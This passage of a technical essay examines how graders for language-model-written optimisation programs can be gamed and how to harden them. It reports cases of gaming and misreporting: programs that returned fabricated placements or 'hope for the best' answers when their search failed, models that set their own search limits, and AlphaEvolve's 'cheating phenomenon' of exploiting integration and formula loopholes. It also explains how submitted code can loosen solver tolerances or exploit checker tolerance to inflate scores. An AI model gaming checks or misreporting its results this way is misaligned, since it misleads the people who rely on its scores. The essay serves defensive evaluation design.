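*FrontierOR* and ConstraintBench (Tso et al.) require a feasible solution as well as a good value, and ConstraintBench explicitly counts integrality as part of feasibility. ConstraintBench also has a quality score that subtracts the distance from the optimum, whether the answer is above or below it. Even if the knapsack's 15.25 passed the feasibility test, it would score 98.3 out of 100, the same as 14.75.

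*OPT-Engine* tests the feasibility of answers that a language model writes without using a solver. An answer must have the right number of variables and satisfy all the constraints. The definition gives Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0 as examples of constraints, and a programmer who implemented only those two would count three quarters of an item as feasible.

The table compares the rules, using the knapsack's reference value of 15 to show how much error in the objective each one permits.

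| Benchmark or evaluation | Error permitted at 15 | Treatment of whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.000001 | decided for each problem, sometimes with two references |
| *Solver-Informed RL*, evaluation | 0.000015 | ignores errors in variable type |
| *OptMATH* | 0.000016 | accepts a match under either type |
| *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (MAMO) | 0.01 | no separate check |
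| *OPT-Engine* | 0.015 | no separate check on solver code |
| Tso and colleagues | 0.015 | required for feasibility |
| *FrontierOR* | 0.15 | returned solution must be feasible |

The 15.025 that passes an integrality tolerance of 0.1 would match the reference only under *FrontierOR*'s rule. The 15.0025 possible at τ = 0.01 would match under the last four rules. Requiring a strict match on value therefore blocks most of these small gains, even without an integrality check, provided the grader has the right reference and doesn't change the variable types.

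### When fractions are harmless

There is a good case for leniency. Tonnes of grain and hours of machine time are divisible, and rounding down a plan to make 10,000.4 bolts loses almost nothing. Where the wording supports both an integer and a continuous reading, failing one of them tests whether the model guessed the problem author's intention. Choosing the wrong variable type is also often a small mistake. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 incorrect outputs from a small language model and found that on average only a third of the variables, constraints and objectives were wrong. It gives the choice between integer and continuous variables as a typical difficulty.

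These arguments support leniency for particular problems, but not for a whole benchmark. Half a plane trip is impossible, unlike half an hour, and when the numbers are small, rounding can change the cost considerably or make the plan infeasible. For yes/no decisions such as packing an item or opening a plant, a fraction usually has no meaning. Such cases are not rare. *OptMATH* classifies 38% of NL4OPT and 99% of MAMO's easier set as having at least some whole-number variables. In Li and Hai's comparison, described earlier, about a third of the NL4OPT references matched only when all the variables were whole. If choosing the variable type is a common difficulty, a benchmark that forgives every such error fails to measure one of the skills it is meant to test.

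Chen and colleagues' approach addresses the fairness objection without this drawback, but it takes expert time. A benchmark's author can reduce the work by solving each reference model with and without the whole-number requirement. If the two optimal values are equal, the variable type can't affect a score based on the objective value, so experts need to decide what the wording allows only for the remaining problems.

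## Code that loosens solver settings or reports its own success

A solver's tolerances are ordinary settings that submitted code can usually change in one line. If the grader relies on the solver's "optimal" status, the submitted code can therefore influence what counts as optimal.

### Settings the code can change

The ranges below come from Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* and from HiGHS.

| Setting | Gurobi | HiGHS |
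|---|---|---|
| Feasibility tolerance | 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ or more |
| Integrality tolerance | 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ or more |
| Optimality tolerance | 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ or more |
| MIP gap, relative or absolute | 0 or more | 0 or more |
| Limit on time or work | 0 or more | 0 or more |

HiGHS has no upper limit on any of these tolerances. Its `kkt_tolerance` option changes all its feasibility and optimality tolerances at once.

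A looser feasibility tolerance lets the solver accept answers that beat the true optimum. The workshop's checker in the first section used a tolerance of 0.01, the maximum Gurobi allows, and passed a plan worth £342.21 although no feasible plan earns more than £342. Loosening the tolerance may also save time on numerically difficult models, since Gurobi warns that tightening it can greatly increase their iteration counts.

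A looser integrality tolerance can have a much larger effect. With Gurobi's maximum of 0.1, the plant from the section on big-M constraints can run while counted as closed if M is above 90, instead of needing an M of 900,000. With M = 1,000, the relaxation's optimum has y = 0.009, which now counts as closed, so the reported cost falls from about £1,018 to £27 unless presolve tightens M first. In HiGHS the code can set the tolerance to 0.5, and then every number counts as whole. The workshop's first relaxation, 3.5 tables for £350, would pass as the final answer with a MIP gap of zero. According to Gurobi, loosening this tolerance rarely reduces the run time.

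The optimality tolerance works in the other direction. The simplex method stops when no variable has a *reduced cost*, the rate at which moving that variable would improve the objective, larger than the tolerance. Suppose the workshop's profit is in millions of pounds. A table then earns 0.0001, a bench 0.00007 and a metre of shelving 0.000021. All three are below 0.01, so at Gurobi's loosest setting the solver could stop before making anything and report a profit of zero as optimal. (Gurobi scales objectives automatically, which may prevent this.)

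A looser MIP gap also makes the answer worse, and it usually saves the most time because the solver can skip much of the proof of optimality. A plan for a single table earns £100 and the first bound is £350, so the relative gap is 2.5. With the limit set to 3, the solver may report that plan as optimal. The absolute gap depends on the objective's units. Its default limit in HiGHS is 10⁻⁶, which is £1,000 if the objective is in billions of pounds. Any plan for the workshop would then be within the limit, even though the code has not changed any settings.

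A shorter time limit also saves time and can leave a worse answer, but this change is at least visible, because the solver returns a time-limit status instead of OPTIMAL.

Some settings that can change the answer don't have "tolerance" in their names. HiGHS treats coefficients at or below `small_matrix_value` as zero, and code can raise that threshold without limit. At 1, the solver treats shelving as using no planks. If the workshop can sell at most 10 metres of shelving, the solver's best plan becomes 2 tables, 2 benches and 10 metres of shelving for £550, which actually needs 24 planks. In Gurobi, code can replace a curved function with straight segments and set the permitted approximation error as high as 10⁶.

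### Statuses that mislead

A status of OPTIMAL means that the solution is optimal for the model the code supplied, under the settings the code chose. AIMMS's *Feasibility* recommends lowering the feasibility tolerance after a solve if the user doubts that the solution is truly optimal. A grader can do the same if it controls the solver call.

A solver can also report OPTIMAL for an answer that violates constraints after unscaling. JuMP's documentation says that this can happen with any solver, but that JuMP's developers could not find a small model that triggers it reliably. Anyone testing a grader will have the same difficulty, so a grader that doesn't check for this case could run for a long time before anyone notices the omission.

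A time limit can lead a grader to reject an optimal answer, or a program to report a suboptimal one as optimal. Gurobi keeps its best answer available after it reaches the limit, so the code can read an objective value whether or not the solver has proven it optimal. Suppose the workshop's solver reaches its time limit with an incumbent of £342, which is optimal, while one branch still has a bound of £345. A grader that requires the status OPTIMAL rejects this answer. If the incumbent is £340 instead, a program that prints the objective without the status presents a worse, unproven answer as the optimum. The outcome can also change between runs because, according to Gurobi, a limit measured in clock time may stop the same calculation at different points. Gurobi's work limit avoids this by counting computation instead of seconds.

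*Local optimisers*, which improve an answer by small steps from a starting point, commonly return a "success" flag when they meet their own stopping rule. For example, the function 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² has slope 12x(x + 2)(x − 1). A method that moves downhill from x = 0.5 arrives at x = 1, where the slope is zero and the value is −5, and reports success. The true minimum is −32, at x = −2. If the method starts at x = 0, a local maximum, the slope is already zero, so it can report success immediately with a value of 0.

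### Recomputing the score

This grader relies on the submitted program for everything:

```
result = run(program, data)
if result.status == "OPTIMAL":
    score = result.objective
else:
    reject
```

The next one uses only the submitted values of the variables:

```
x = run(program, copy of data).variables
for each variable that must be whole:
    reject unless |x_i − nearest integer| ≤ τ
for each constraint and bound in the grader's own model:
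    reject unless violation(x, data) ≤ ε
score = objective(x, data)
```

Suppose three programs for the workshop all report OPTIMAL. The first returns 3.5 tables for £350, the second returns the £550 plan that needs 24 planks, and the third returns the correct plan but prints a profit of £400. The first grader gives them scores of 350, 550 and 400. The second grader, with solver-sized tolerances, rejects the first two programs' answers and gives the third a score of 342.

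The second version rejects a plan unless the violation is small, because a program can return NaN, the value that represents an undefined result. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a test that rejects only when the violation *exceeds* ε would let it through. The second version also gives the program a copy of the data. In Python, a function can alter a list or dictionary that the caller passes to it, so without the copy a program could raise the stock from 14 planks to 15 before the grader checks the plan. Running the program in a separate process is safer still.

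Recomputing requires a correct set of constraints, which someone has to write for each problem. In *OptiHive*, Bouscary and Amin (2025) have a language model write both the solvers and the tests. Each generated solver reports its own status (OPTIMAL, TIME LIMIT or INFEASIBLE) and objective. Each test is supposed to pass an answer only if the answer is feasible and the reported objective matches the true one. Because the tests can also be wrong, a statistical model uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate the error rates of solvers and tests together.

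Bouscary and Amin note that choosing a solver by its average objective alone can favour one that too often reports infeasible answers as feasible. Their selection rule therefore adds a penalty for each infeasible answer, by default ten times the largest objective value that any solver reported. Suppose every test problem has a feasible answer, the goal is to minimise cost, and the largest reported cost is £150. One solver returns only feasible answers and averages £100. Another averages £80 on its feasible answers, but 5% of its answers are infeasible. The second solver's score is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 1,500 = £151, so the rule selects the first.

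On the most complex problems tested, the method raised the share of optimal results from 5% to 92%. It depends on tests that fail in different ways. If every generated test had the same loose tolerance, they would all pass the same slightly infeasible answers, and the statistical model could not detect the error without disagreement between tests.

### How often well-formed answers fail

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured how often generated programs return correctly formatted but wrong answers. Three language models wrote programs for 100 problems in scheduling, packing, routing and similar fields. They wrote versions of each program in plain Python with their own search procedure, in Python with the OR-Tools solver CP-SAT, and in the modelling language MiniZinc with the same solver. Each program had 256 seconds per instance. A separate verifier checked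 the answer for feasibility and, where the problem had an objective, for optimality.

One version of the prompt asked only for a correct solver, and the other also asked for efficiency. The table gives the share of well-formed answers that failed verification, first with the plain prompt and then with the efficiency prompt.

| Model | Python alone | Python and OR-Tools | MiniZinc and OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
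| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.1% → 48.1% | 16.1% → 32.2% | 11.2% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18.8% → 19.3% | 10.7% → 11.3% | 7.6% → 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.4% → 15.9% | 12.2% → 11.3% | 7.5% → 10.9% |

MiniZinc programs returned answers less often than OR-Tools programs, but failed least often when they did. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc programs returned an answer on 57% of instances and a correct answer on 52%, compared with 79% and 70% for its OR-Tools programs. The figures cover 2,565 of the benchmark's 4,577 instances, because the study dropped those that its reference solver could not validate in time.

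CP-SAT works only with whole numbers, so the wrong answers from the OR-Tools programs did not come from numerical tolerances. Most of them broke a constraint in the reference model. Wang and colleagues examined 750 such cases by hand and traced all of them to the translation from words into code. In 38%, the main fault was one or two missing constraints. CP-SAT then solves the incomplete model and reports OPTIMAL.

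Another 36% came from a mismatch in the output format, which somewhat inflates the failure rates. In a kidney-exchange problem, for example, all three models listed an unmatched participant as their own successor, and the verifier rejected this. The problem description did not specify how to mark unmatched participants. A grader that checks variables needs an exact specification of how the program should write them.

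Some of the plain Python programs returned a made-up answer when their search failed. One problem is to pack small squares into a large one without overlaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for it stopped searching after a fixed number of steps and returned a false placement. If there were more than 34 squares, it didn't search at all and put every square in the same corner. A DeepSeek-V3.2 program for a chess problem ended with a simple row-by-row path and the comment "hope for the best". Wang and colleagues count about 330 wrong answers of this kind on five problems.

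The development process did not discourage these answers, because neither of its two checks tested the constraints. Before the final evaluation, the study checked whether each program ran and returned the right format on a small instance, and whether it finished a harder instance within 30 seconds. A program that instantly returned nonsense in the right format could pass both checks. The language model had up to four rounds to revise a program that failed, and the study evaluated the latest version even if it still failed.

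Wang and colleagues also observed language models setting their own time limits. They say this happened frequently, though they give no figure, and would have cut searches short unnoticed. They changed the prompt to forbid such limits and imposed the time limit from outside. The instruction for plain Python ruled out limits measured by the clock, but the square-packing program capped the number of search steps instead, which has much the same effect.

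### Bounds that nobody has proved

The efficiency prompt encouraged programs to add tight bounds on the objective. An invalid bound can remove the best answer as well as useless parts of the search. If someone adds s ≤ 1 to the workshop model because they believe the best plan never needs more than a metre of shelving, the solver returns 2 tables and 2 benches for £340 and reports OPTIMAL. That status is correct for the altered model, whose optimum is £340.

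In the study, 13.5% of the OR-Tools programs written under the efficiency prompt contained signs of an unverified bound. Correctness among these programs was 6.7 percentage points lower than with the plain prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, but 2.8 points higher for GPT-5.3-Codex and 2.2 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had only 10 to 19 such programs. The detection method looked for comments and code typical of unverified bounds, so it also counted bounds that were valid.

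For a printing problem, GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the solver's minimisation with a search that relied on a hand-derived limit, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%. For a bus-driver problem, it treated a lower bound from the input data as the optimum and removed the objective from its MiniZinc program. The share of correct answers fell from 75% to 8%.

The programs gained very little speed in return, with median speed-ups between 1.03 and 1.12. In plain Python and OR-Tools, 40–63% of the instances that both versions solved correctly ran more slowly under the efficiency prompt.

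### Speed tests and loose tolerances

Wang and colleagues did not count changed tolerances, so their study gives no rate for code that saves time this way. The SCS example in JuMP's documentation shows how much time a looser tolerance can save. SCS took 0.062 seconds to reach a near-zero objective at an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and 0.249 seconds to reach a nearly correct one at 10⁻⁶. The looser run was about four times as fast, and its less accurate objective looked better.

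A speed test that accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁴ and has no reference optimum would rank the loose run higher on both counts. Code that uses SCS would not need to change a setting, since 10⁻⁴ is the solver's default. Choosing a solver with loose defaults has the same effect as loosening a strict one, but a search of the code for altered tolerances would not detect it.

Loosening the MIP gap gives a program a speed advantage without making its answer infeasible. *FrontierOR* sets a target of a feasible answer within 1% of Gurobi's reference value in no more than the reference time. To meet this target, a program could submit the same model to the same solver with a gap of just under 1%. The solver would stop once it had proven that its answer was close enough, whereas a reference run with a tighter gap would continue. This is a sensible way to meet the target, but the gain in speed does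 not measure the quality of the algorithm. To compare algorithms, the benchmark would have to time both runs to the same gap.

### Good reasons to change a setting

Many changes to a solver's settings are ordinary practice. Gurobi describes the MIP gap as a common stopping criterion, and closing the last fraction of a per cent of the gap is rarely worth hours of computation if the demand figures are estimates. Gurobi also supplies a tool that searches for settings to reduce the time to a proven optimum. A looser feasibility tolerance can be necessary for correctness, since AIMMS warns that Gurobi may wrongly report a problem as infeasible if the tolerance is too low.

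Changing solver settings can also make an answer more reliable. Setting Gurobi's `IntegralityFocus` to 1 makes the solver look for answers that remain nearly feasible when the integer variables are rounded. This slows the solver modestly and reduces, but doesn't always prevent, answers that use the integrality tolerance to get around big-M constraints.

A loosened integrality tolerance is harder to justify because it rarely saves time. Even so, the loosened setting doesn't show why the code changed it, which a later section discusses.

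### Fixing, recording or ignoring the settings

A grader can fix the settings by overriding the program's choices just before the solve. This makes runs comparable, but it works only if the grader knows which solver the program uses and controls the call. It doesn't prevent changes to the model itself, such as writing the plank limit as 14.01. Code may also undo some of the fixed values, because according to Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* it can change the limits on time, work and the number of search nodes while the solver is running. If a model needs a looser tolerance for numerical reasons, fixed settings may make a correct program fail.

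If the grader records the solver settings, the program can still choose them and a reader can see what it chose. The grader should read the values from the solver after the run rather than from the log, because the program can turn off the log with a single option in either Gurobi or HiGHS. However, when a program sends its problem to a Gurobi server, the server always keeps a log.

The most reliable approach is to ignore the settings and check the answer, as in the second piece of pseudocode. This works for any solver, and for programs that don't use one. Loosening a tolerance then helps only if the answer still passes the grader's own limits. To judge optimality, the grader still needs a reference optimum or a dual bound from its own run. If speed is part of the grade, the grader should measure the time itself and compare only programs whose answers meet the same limits on violation and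 distance from the optimum.

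## Circle packing and other searches against tolerant checkers

Open mathematical problems have no reference optimum, so an answer that violates the constraints slightly, within the checker's tolerance, can become the new record. Several teams now use language models to search for records on these problems. For one geometry problem, they have published enough detail to calculate how much the tolerances could have contributed to their results.

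### How program search works

The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and a grader runs and scores these. The highest-scoring versions become the starting material for later rounds. In the mode Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search procedure, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. It may try millions of candidates in that time.

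This process carries forward any gain from a tolerance. If the best object so far breaks a constraint by an amount the grader permits, later programs start from that object and have to beat its score, so a strictly feasible object that scores slightly lower doesn't count as progress. *EVODUET* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which adds web search to this kind of system, defines a discovery as any score better than the previous best, so even a very small margin can matter. The system can also generate eight candidates from one prompt, and it then passes on only the best valid one.

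### Twenty-six circles in a unit square

The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An answer gives a centre and a radius for each circle. The grader checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs of circles, the centres are at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii.

A simple answer is a grid of 25 circles of radius 0.1, plus one of radius 0.0414 in a gap, for a sum of radii of 2.5414. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.634 as the best known sum before AlphaEvolve. Nobody has proven what the optimum is, and *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimality proofs exist only for trivial cases of this problem.

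The circles' areas can't total more than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the radii are equal. The sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. This upper limit would expose a gross error, but it is 9% above the best known answer, so it can't reveal the use of a small tolerance.

The search systems don't all apply the same rules. The table gives the tolerances and scores that Wang and colleagues report. ShinkaEvolve comes from the company Sakana AI. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. Wang and colleagues' own system, ThetaEvolve, uses OpenEvolve's checker.

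| System | Permitted violation | Best sum under that rule |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | none | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | 2.635983283 |
| ThetaEvolve, with OpenEvolve's checker | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 |

Wang and colleagues treat the strict and tolerant versions as separate tasks, and they get strict answers by slightly shrinking the radii in tolerant ones. They claim a new record of 2.63598308, which appears to be a strict value.

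### The most that a tolerance can add

If the tolerance is ε, the first circle in a five-circle row of the grid may cross the left side by ε, each of the four neighbouring pairs may overlap by ε, and the last circle may cross the right side by ε. The five diameters can then total 1 + 6ε instead of 1, so each radius can rise from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.6ε. The sum of all 25 radii in the grid then rises by 15ε.

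A similar argument covers every arrangement of n circles. The checker accepts an answer if

```
distance(i, j) ≥ r_i + r_j − ε         for every pair
r_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i + ε            and the same for y_i
```

where r_i is the radius of circle i and (x_i, y_i) is its centre. Now subtract ε/2 from every radius and call the result s_i. The conditions become

```
distance(i, j) ≥ s_i + s_j             for every pair
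s_i − ε/2 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 + ε/2 − s_i        and the same for y_i
```

The smaller circles don't overlap at all, and they fit exactly inside a square that runs from −ε/2 to 1 + ε/2. This square has sides of length 1 + ε. If S is the best strict sum for the unit square, the best sum for the larger square is (1 + ε)S. Adding ε/2 back to each of the n radii gives

```
best accepted sum  =  (1 + ε) S + nε/2
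```

The steps also work in reverse, so an answer with this sum exists. For 26 circles, S is about 2.636 and the gain is (2.636 + 13)ε, or about 15.6ε. Two thirds of the gain comes from letting circles overlap and one third from letting them cross the borders. This formula is exact even though the distance constraints are nonlinear, whereas the earlier ceiling based on dual values applies only to linear programs.

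Each additional circle adds about half a tolerance to the gain. With 1,000 circles the gain exceeds 500ε, while the area argument limits the sum to 17.8, so the gain relative to the score is almost five times as large as with 26 circles.

The formula assumes that the checker measures distances. Berthold and colleagues' model compares squared distances instead, which avoids square roots. A tolerance of ε on the squares permits two circles of radius 0.1 to overlap by about 2.5ε, and smaller circles can overlap by more. Two checkers with the same ε can therefore permit different overlaps.

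### Which differences between records are real

ShinkaEvolve's tolerance of 10⁻⁷ can add at most 0.0000016 to its score. Its lead over AlphaEvolve is 0.00012, which is 77 times as large. Even OpenEvolve's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add only 0.0000156, so tolerance can't explain the lead. The shapes of the packings also support this conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's packing is symmetric, while their own is asymmetric and looks much like ShinkaEvolve's.

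Tolerance could easily decide whether ShinkaEvolve or ThetaEvolve ranks higher. ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283 exceeds ThetaEvolve's 2.63598308 by about 0.0000002, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ can add about eight times that much. If both systems found the same arrangement, overlaps of just over 10⁻⁸ between circles would be enough to produce the difference.

The order is harder to settle because Wang and colleagues give two figures for ShinkaEvolve's score. It is 2.635983283 in their task description but 2.63598283 in the table that presents ThetaEvolve as the new leader. The shorter number may be the longer one with a 3 missing, in which case ThetaEvolve's value is lower than the score it is supposed to beat. The shorter number may instead be a strict score, since ShinkaEvolve reports one value at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and another at zero. ThetaEvolve would then lead by 0.00000025. Checking both sets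 of coordinates with the same strict program would resolve this.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) mainly claim efficiency. Their system beat AlphaEvolve's score within 150 program evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. The program it found arranges the circles in a spiral, then alternates between random changes and SLSQP, a standard local optimiser. Wang and colleagues' program takes about 3 seconds to find its packing, compared with about 75 seconds for ShinkaEvolve's. The tolerance affects the score in the seventh decimal, which is far too little to explain these differences.

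The formula also helps interpret reinforcement learning results. Wang and colleagues ran ThetaEvolve on an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without training the model during the search, using three random seeds for each setting.

| Setting | Mean of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| With training, 65 steps | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 |
| Without training, 65 steps | 2.6354195 | 2.6359831 |
| Without training, 100 steps | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |

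The best runs differ by at most 0.0000026, well below the 0.0000156 that the tolerance allows, so they provide no evidence that training led to better packings. However, the trained runs averaged 0.00003 more than the longer untrained runs, about twice what the tolerance could explain, so at least one untrained run must have ended with a worse packing. With a smaller model, training raised the best score from 2.2491 to 2.5225, far more than the tolerance could explain.

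If 2.63598308 is the best strict sum for this arrangement, the run that scored 2.6359857 must have broken at least one constraint by at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of the permitted violation. In their printed prompts, Wang and colleagues give a target sum and a time limit but don't mention the tolerance. They also recommend the optimisation functions in SciPy, a Python library. Local optimisers of this kind commonly leave small constraint errors, so the violation could be a by-product of the method.

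### Rewards and advice near the limit

Under ThetaEvolve's scoring rule, a tolerance affects a search and a training run differently. A program scores −0.1 if its packing fails the validity check, and the sum of the radii if it passes. Moving from strict feasibility to the edge of the tolerance adds at most 0.0000156 to the score, while going just past the edge drops it from about 2.636 to −0.1.

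The edge of the tolerance is a poor target for a training run that rewards the average score, because the gain is worth the risk only if fewer than about one attempt in 175,000 fails. A search that keeps its best answer loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so it can make thousands of attempts near the edge and keep the highest-scoring one that passes. ThetaEvolve combines this kind of training and search, generating 512 programs in each step.

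Wang and colleagues also guarded against tampering. Each program must save its packing to a separate file, and the checking code sits in a file that the program can't change. This stops a program from rewriting the test, but it doesn't affect how much violation the test allows.

In another system, a language model included the tolerance in its advice for later prompts. *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap model to write most of the programs and occasionally calls an expensive one. After every 50 evaluations, the cheap model also rewrites a short note on what has worked and what has failed, which is included in about a third of subsequent prompts. One task is to pack 21 circles into a rectangle with a fixed perimeter. By the end of one run, the first item in the note was to keep the centres of any two circles at least "the sum of their radii minus the tolerance" apart.

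The language model that wrote the note is given the task description and typical error messages from the evaluator, so it probably took the rule from one of these. The note's advice could have changed the score very little. For 21 circles in such a rectangle, the formula gives a gain of about 12.9ε, or 0.000013 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In Ha and colleagues' comparison of search strategies, their system's scores on this task had a standard deviation of 0.011 over three runs, more than 800 times that gain.

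Tolerance had little to do with most of the failures in that run either. Ha and colleagues found that a looser tolerance would have admitted almost none of the rejected packings. The most common fault was overlapping circles. Typically, a program had enlarged the circles or stretched the layout to fill the rectangle and then returned the result without checking it again.

Many programs in the run, including the best one, ended by shrinking the packing just enough to remove every overlap. The shrinking can stop when no overlap remains, or earlier, when every overlap is within the tolerance. A program that followed the first item in the note would stop at the earlier point.

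### Turning a tolerant packing into a strict one

A grader can repair a packing in the same way. Suppose it receives the packing that scored 2.6359857 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The simplest repair is to subtract 10⁻⁶ from every radius. This removes any overlap or border crossing and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026, to 2.6359597. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show that their packings beat AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276 even under the strict rule.

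The derivation above gives a repair that loses less. The grader subtracts half of 10⁻⁶ from every radius, which leaves a strict packing in a square with sides of 1.000001, and then scales everything down to the unit square, giving 2.6359701. Both figures are guaranteed even if the packing uses the whole tolerance everywhere. If the largest violation is only 2 × 10⁻⁷, the grader can use that in place of 10⁻⁶ and lose a fifth as much.

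If the centres stay in place, the best repair is to recalculate the radii. The distances are already known, so each constraint only limits a radius or the sum of two radii. Maximising the sum of all 26 radii is then a linear program, much like the second solve for integer problems in the section on big-M constraints. The optimal sum is at least as large as the total from subtracting 10⁻⁶ from each radius, because those smaller radii also satisfy the constraints. The grader still has to check the new radii, because the linear program's solver has its own tolerance.

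Many circles in a good packing touch exactly, so rounding can make a checker with no tolerance reject a correct packing, as it did with the van's load in the first section. Programs graded by such a checker have to leave a small margin. With a margin of 10⁻¹², they lose about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the score, which would not change the order of any records in the table.

### Loopholes in other AlphaEvolve problems

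Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. They attribute some loopholes to graders that tested only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many, and others to graders that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The first kind of loophole exists even when the tolerance is zero. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the grader tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes because it is zero at two of these points and positive at the others, but its value at x = 0.15 is −0.0025. For a function this smooth, a finer grid reduces the largest violation the grader can miss, but a function that varies more rapidly can still fall below zero between the new points.

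The clearest case in the paper involves numerical integration. The problem asks for a function that maximises a ratio of integrals. Other mathematicians had proven that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, and the best known example reached about 0.37. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It always found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

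For example, the function 1 + cos(20πx) averages 1 between 0 and 1, so its integral over that interval is 1. But if a program samples it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, every sample equals 2, and so does the estimated integral. The error is 100%, compared with less than 0.001% from the tolerance in the circle problem.

This was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, and they didn't rerun it with a better grader. They say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This should work well because a program can calculate the integrals of a step function exactly from its heights. The overlap between a step function and a shifted copy of itself also changes linearly with the shift between consecutive multiples of the interval width. Its smallest value is therefore at one of these multiples or at an end of the permitted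 range, and a program can check them all.

They used step functions for several related problems. Wang and colleagues reprint the scoring code for one of them. The heights in that problem can't be negative, so the code replaces any negative height with zero before it calculates the score. Heights of 3 and −2 therefore score the same as 3 and 0. A program gains nothing from a slightly negative height, so the grader needs no tolerance for this constraint.

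Another problem in this group allows negative heights, and the fault was in the formula. The score depends on the largest absolute value in a list of numbers derived from the heights, and lower scores are better. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's code found the largest number first and then took its absolute value. For heights of 3 and −2, the list is 9, −12 and 4. The code uses 9 and gives a score of 36, but the stated problem requires 12, which gives a score of 48.

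AlphaEvolve's reported result of 1.4557 was therefore valid only for the version in the code. Wang and colleagues corrected their own grader and reached 1.4930, which they warn readers not to compare with the earlier figure. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate questions and give AlphaEvolve's best results as 1.4557 for the version in the code and 1.4688 for the other. These two results differ by about 0.9%, roughly 1,500 times the relative gain from a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in circle packing.

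For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues checked the answer with a second method. One such problem asks for an arrangement of thin triangles that covers as little area as possible. The main grader calculated the area with a geometry library, and the team also estimated it independently by testing many points. An error in the library's handling of nearly parallel edges would be unlikely to affect both methods in the same way.

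The researchers using AlphaEvolve took the most care with kissing numbers. The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve had to place a given number of spheres, and the grader added up the overlaps between them. A tolerance could change the answer by a whole sphere. In two dimensions, the kissing number is 6. Seven unit circles spaced evenly around the central one have neighbouring centres 1.736 apart instead of 2, so a grader that allowed each neighbouring pair to overlap by 0.265 would accept 7 as the kissing number.

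In higher dimensions, nobody knows in advance how small an overlap might let in an extra sphere, so no tolerance is safe without further argument. Georgiev and colleagues required the total overlap to be below about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic can't measure overlaps that small, so the check needs higher precision. They used this method to raise the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

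### The same problems in general-purpose solvers

Berthold and colleagues tested whether these problems need a language model. They wrote the circle problem as equations and inequalities and gave it to unmodified versions of two solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP, which both handle nonlinear constraints. They then checked every answer with the validation code from AlphaEvolve's repository.

For 32 circles in a unit square, both solvers found a packing whose radii sum to 2.93957, compared with 2.93794 for AlphaEvolve's. The formula gives a gain of about 18.9ε, so a checker would need a tolerance of about 0.00009, some 90 times a typical solver tolerance, to produce an improvement of this size. The solvers' packing is therefore better, even if small errors affected its last digits.

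The solvers also reached a sum of 2.63930 for 26 circles in a rectangle with a perimeter of 4, instead of a square. This sum isn't comparable with the records above, because the solver could choose the rectangle's proportions. Choosing them adds about 0.0033 to the sum, more than 200 times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can add. A grader that checked the perimeter but not the individual sides would therefore inflate scores far more than one with a loose tolerance.

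The limited precision of published records also restricts what anyone can claim. Berthold and colleagues suspect that they found further improvements, but the list of earlier packings gives only three decimals. At that precision, a real improvement of 0.0004 may not show up, and neither does the effect of a 10⁻⁶ tolerance. The tolerance matters when teams compare scores to seven or more decimals, as they now do for 26 circles.

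Another problem from the same study avoids the issue entirely. The goal is to place a set of points so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible relative to the smallest. For 16 points in the plane, the solvers lowered the square of this ratio from 12.88927 to 12.88924, a much smaller relative improvement than in the 32-circle problem. In the solver's model, which treats the largest and smallest distances as constraints, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could account for nearly half of this improvement.

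A grader can calculate the ratio directly from the coordinates instead of relying on that model, because any set of distinct points has a largest and a smallest distance. An answer then has no constraints to break, and the only error is rounding, which is far smaller than 0.00003.

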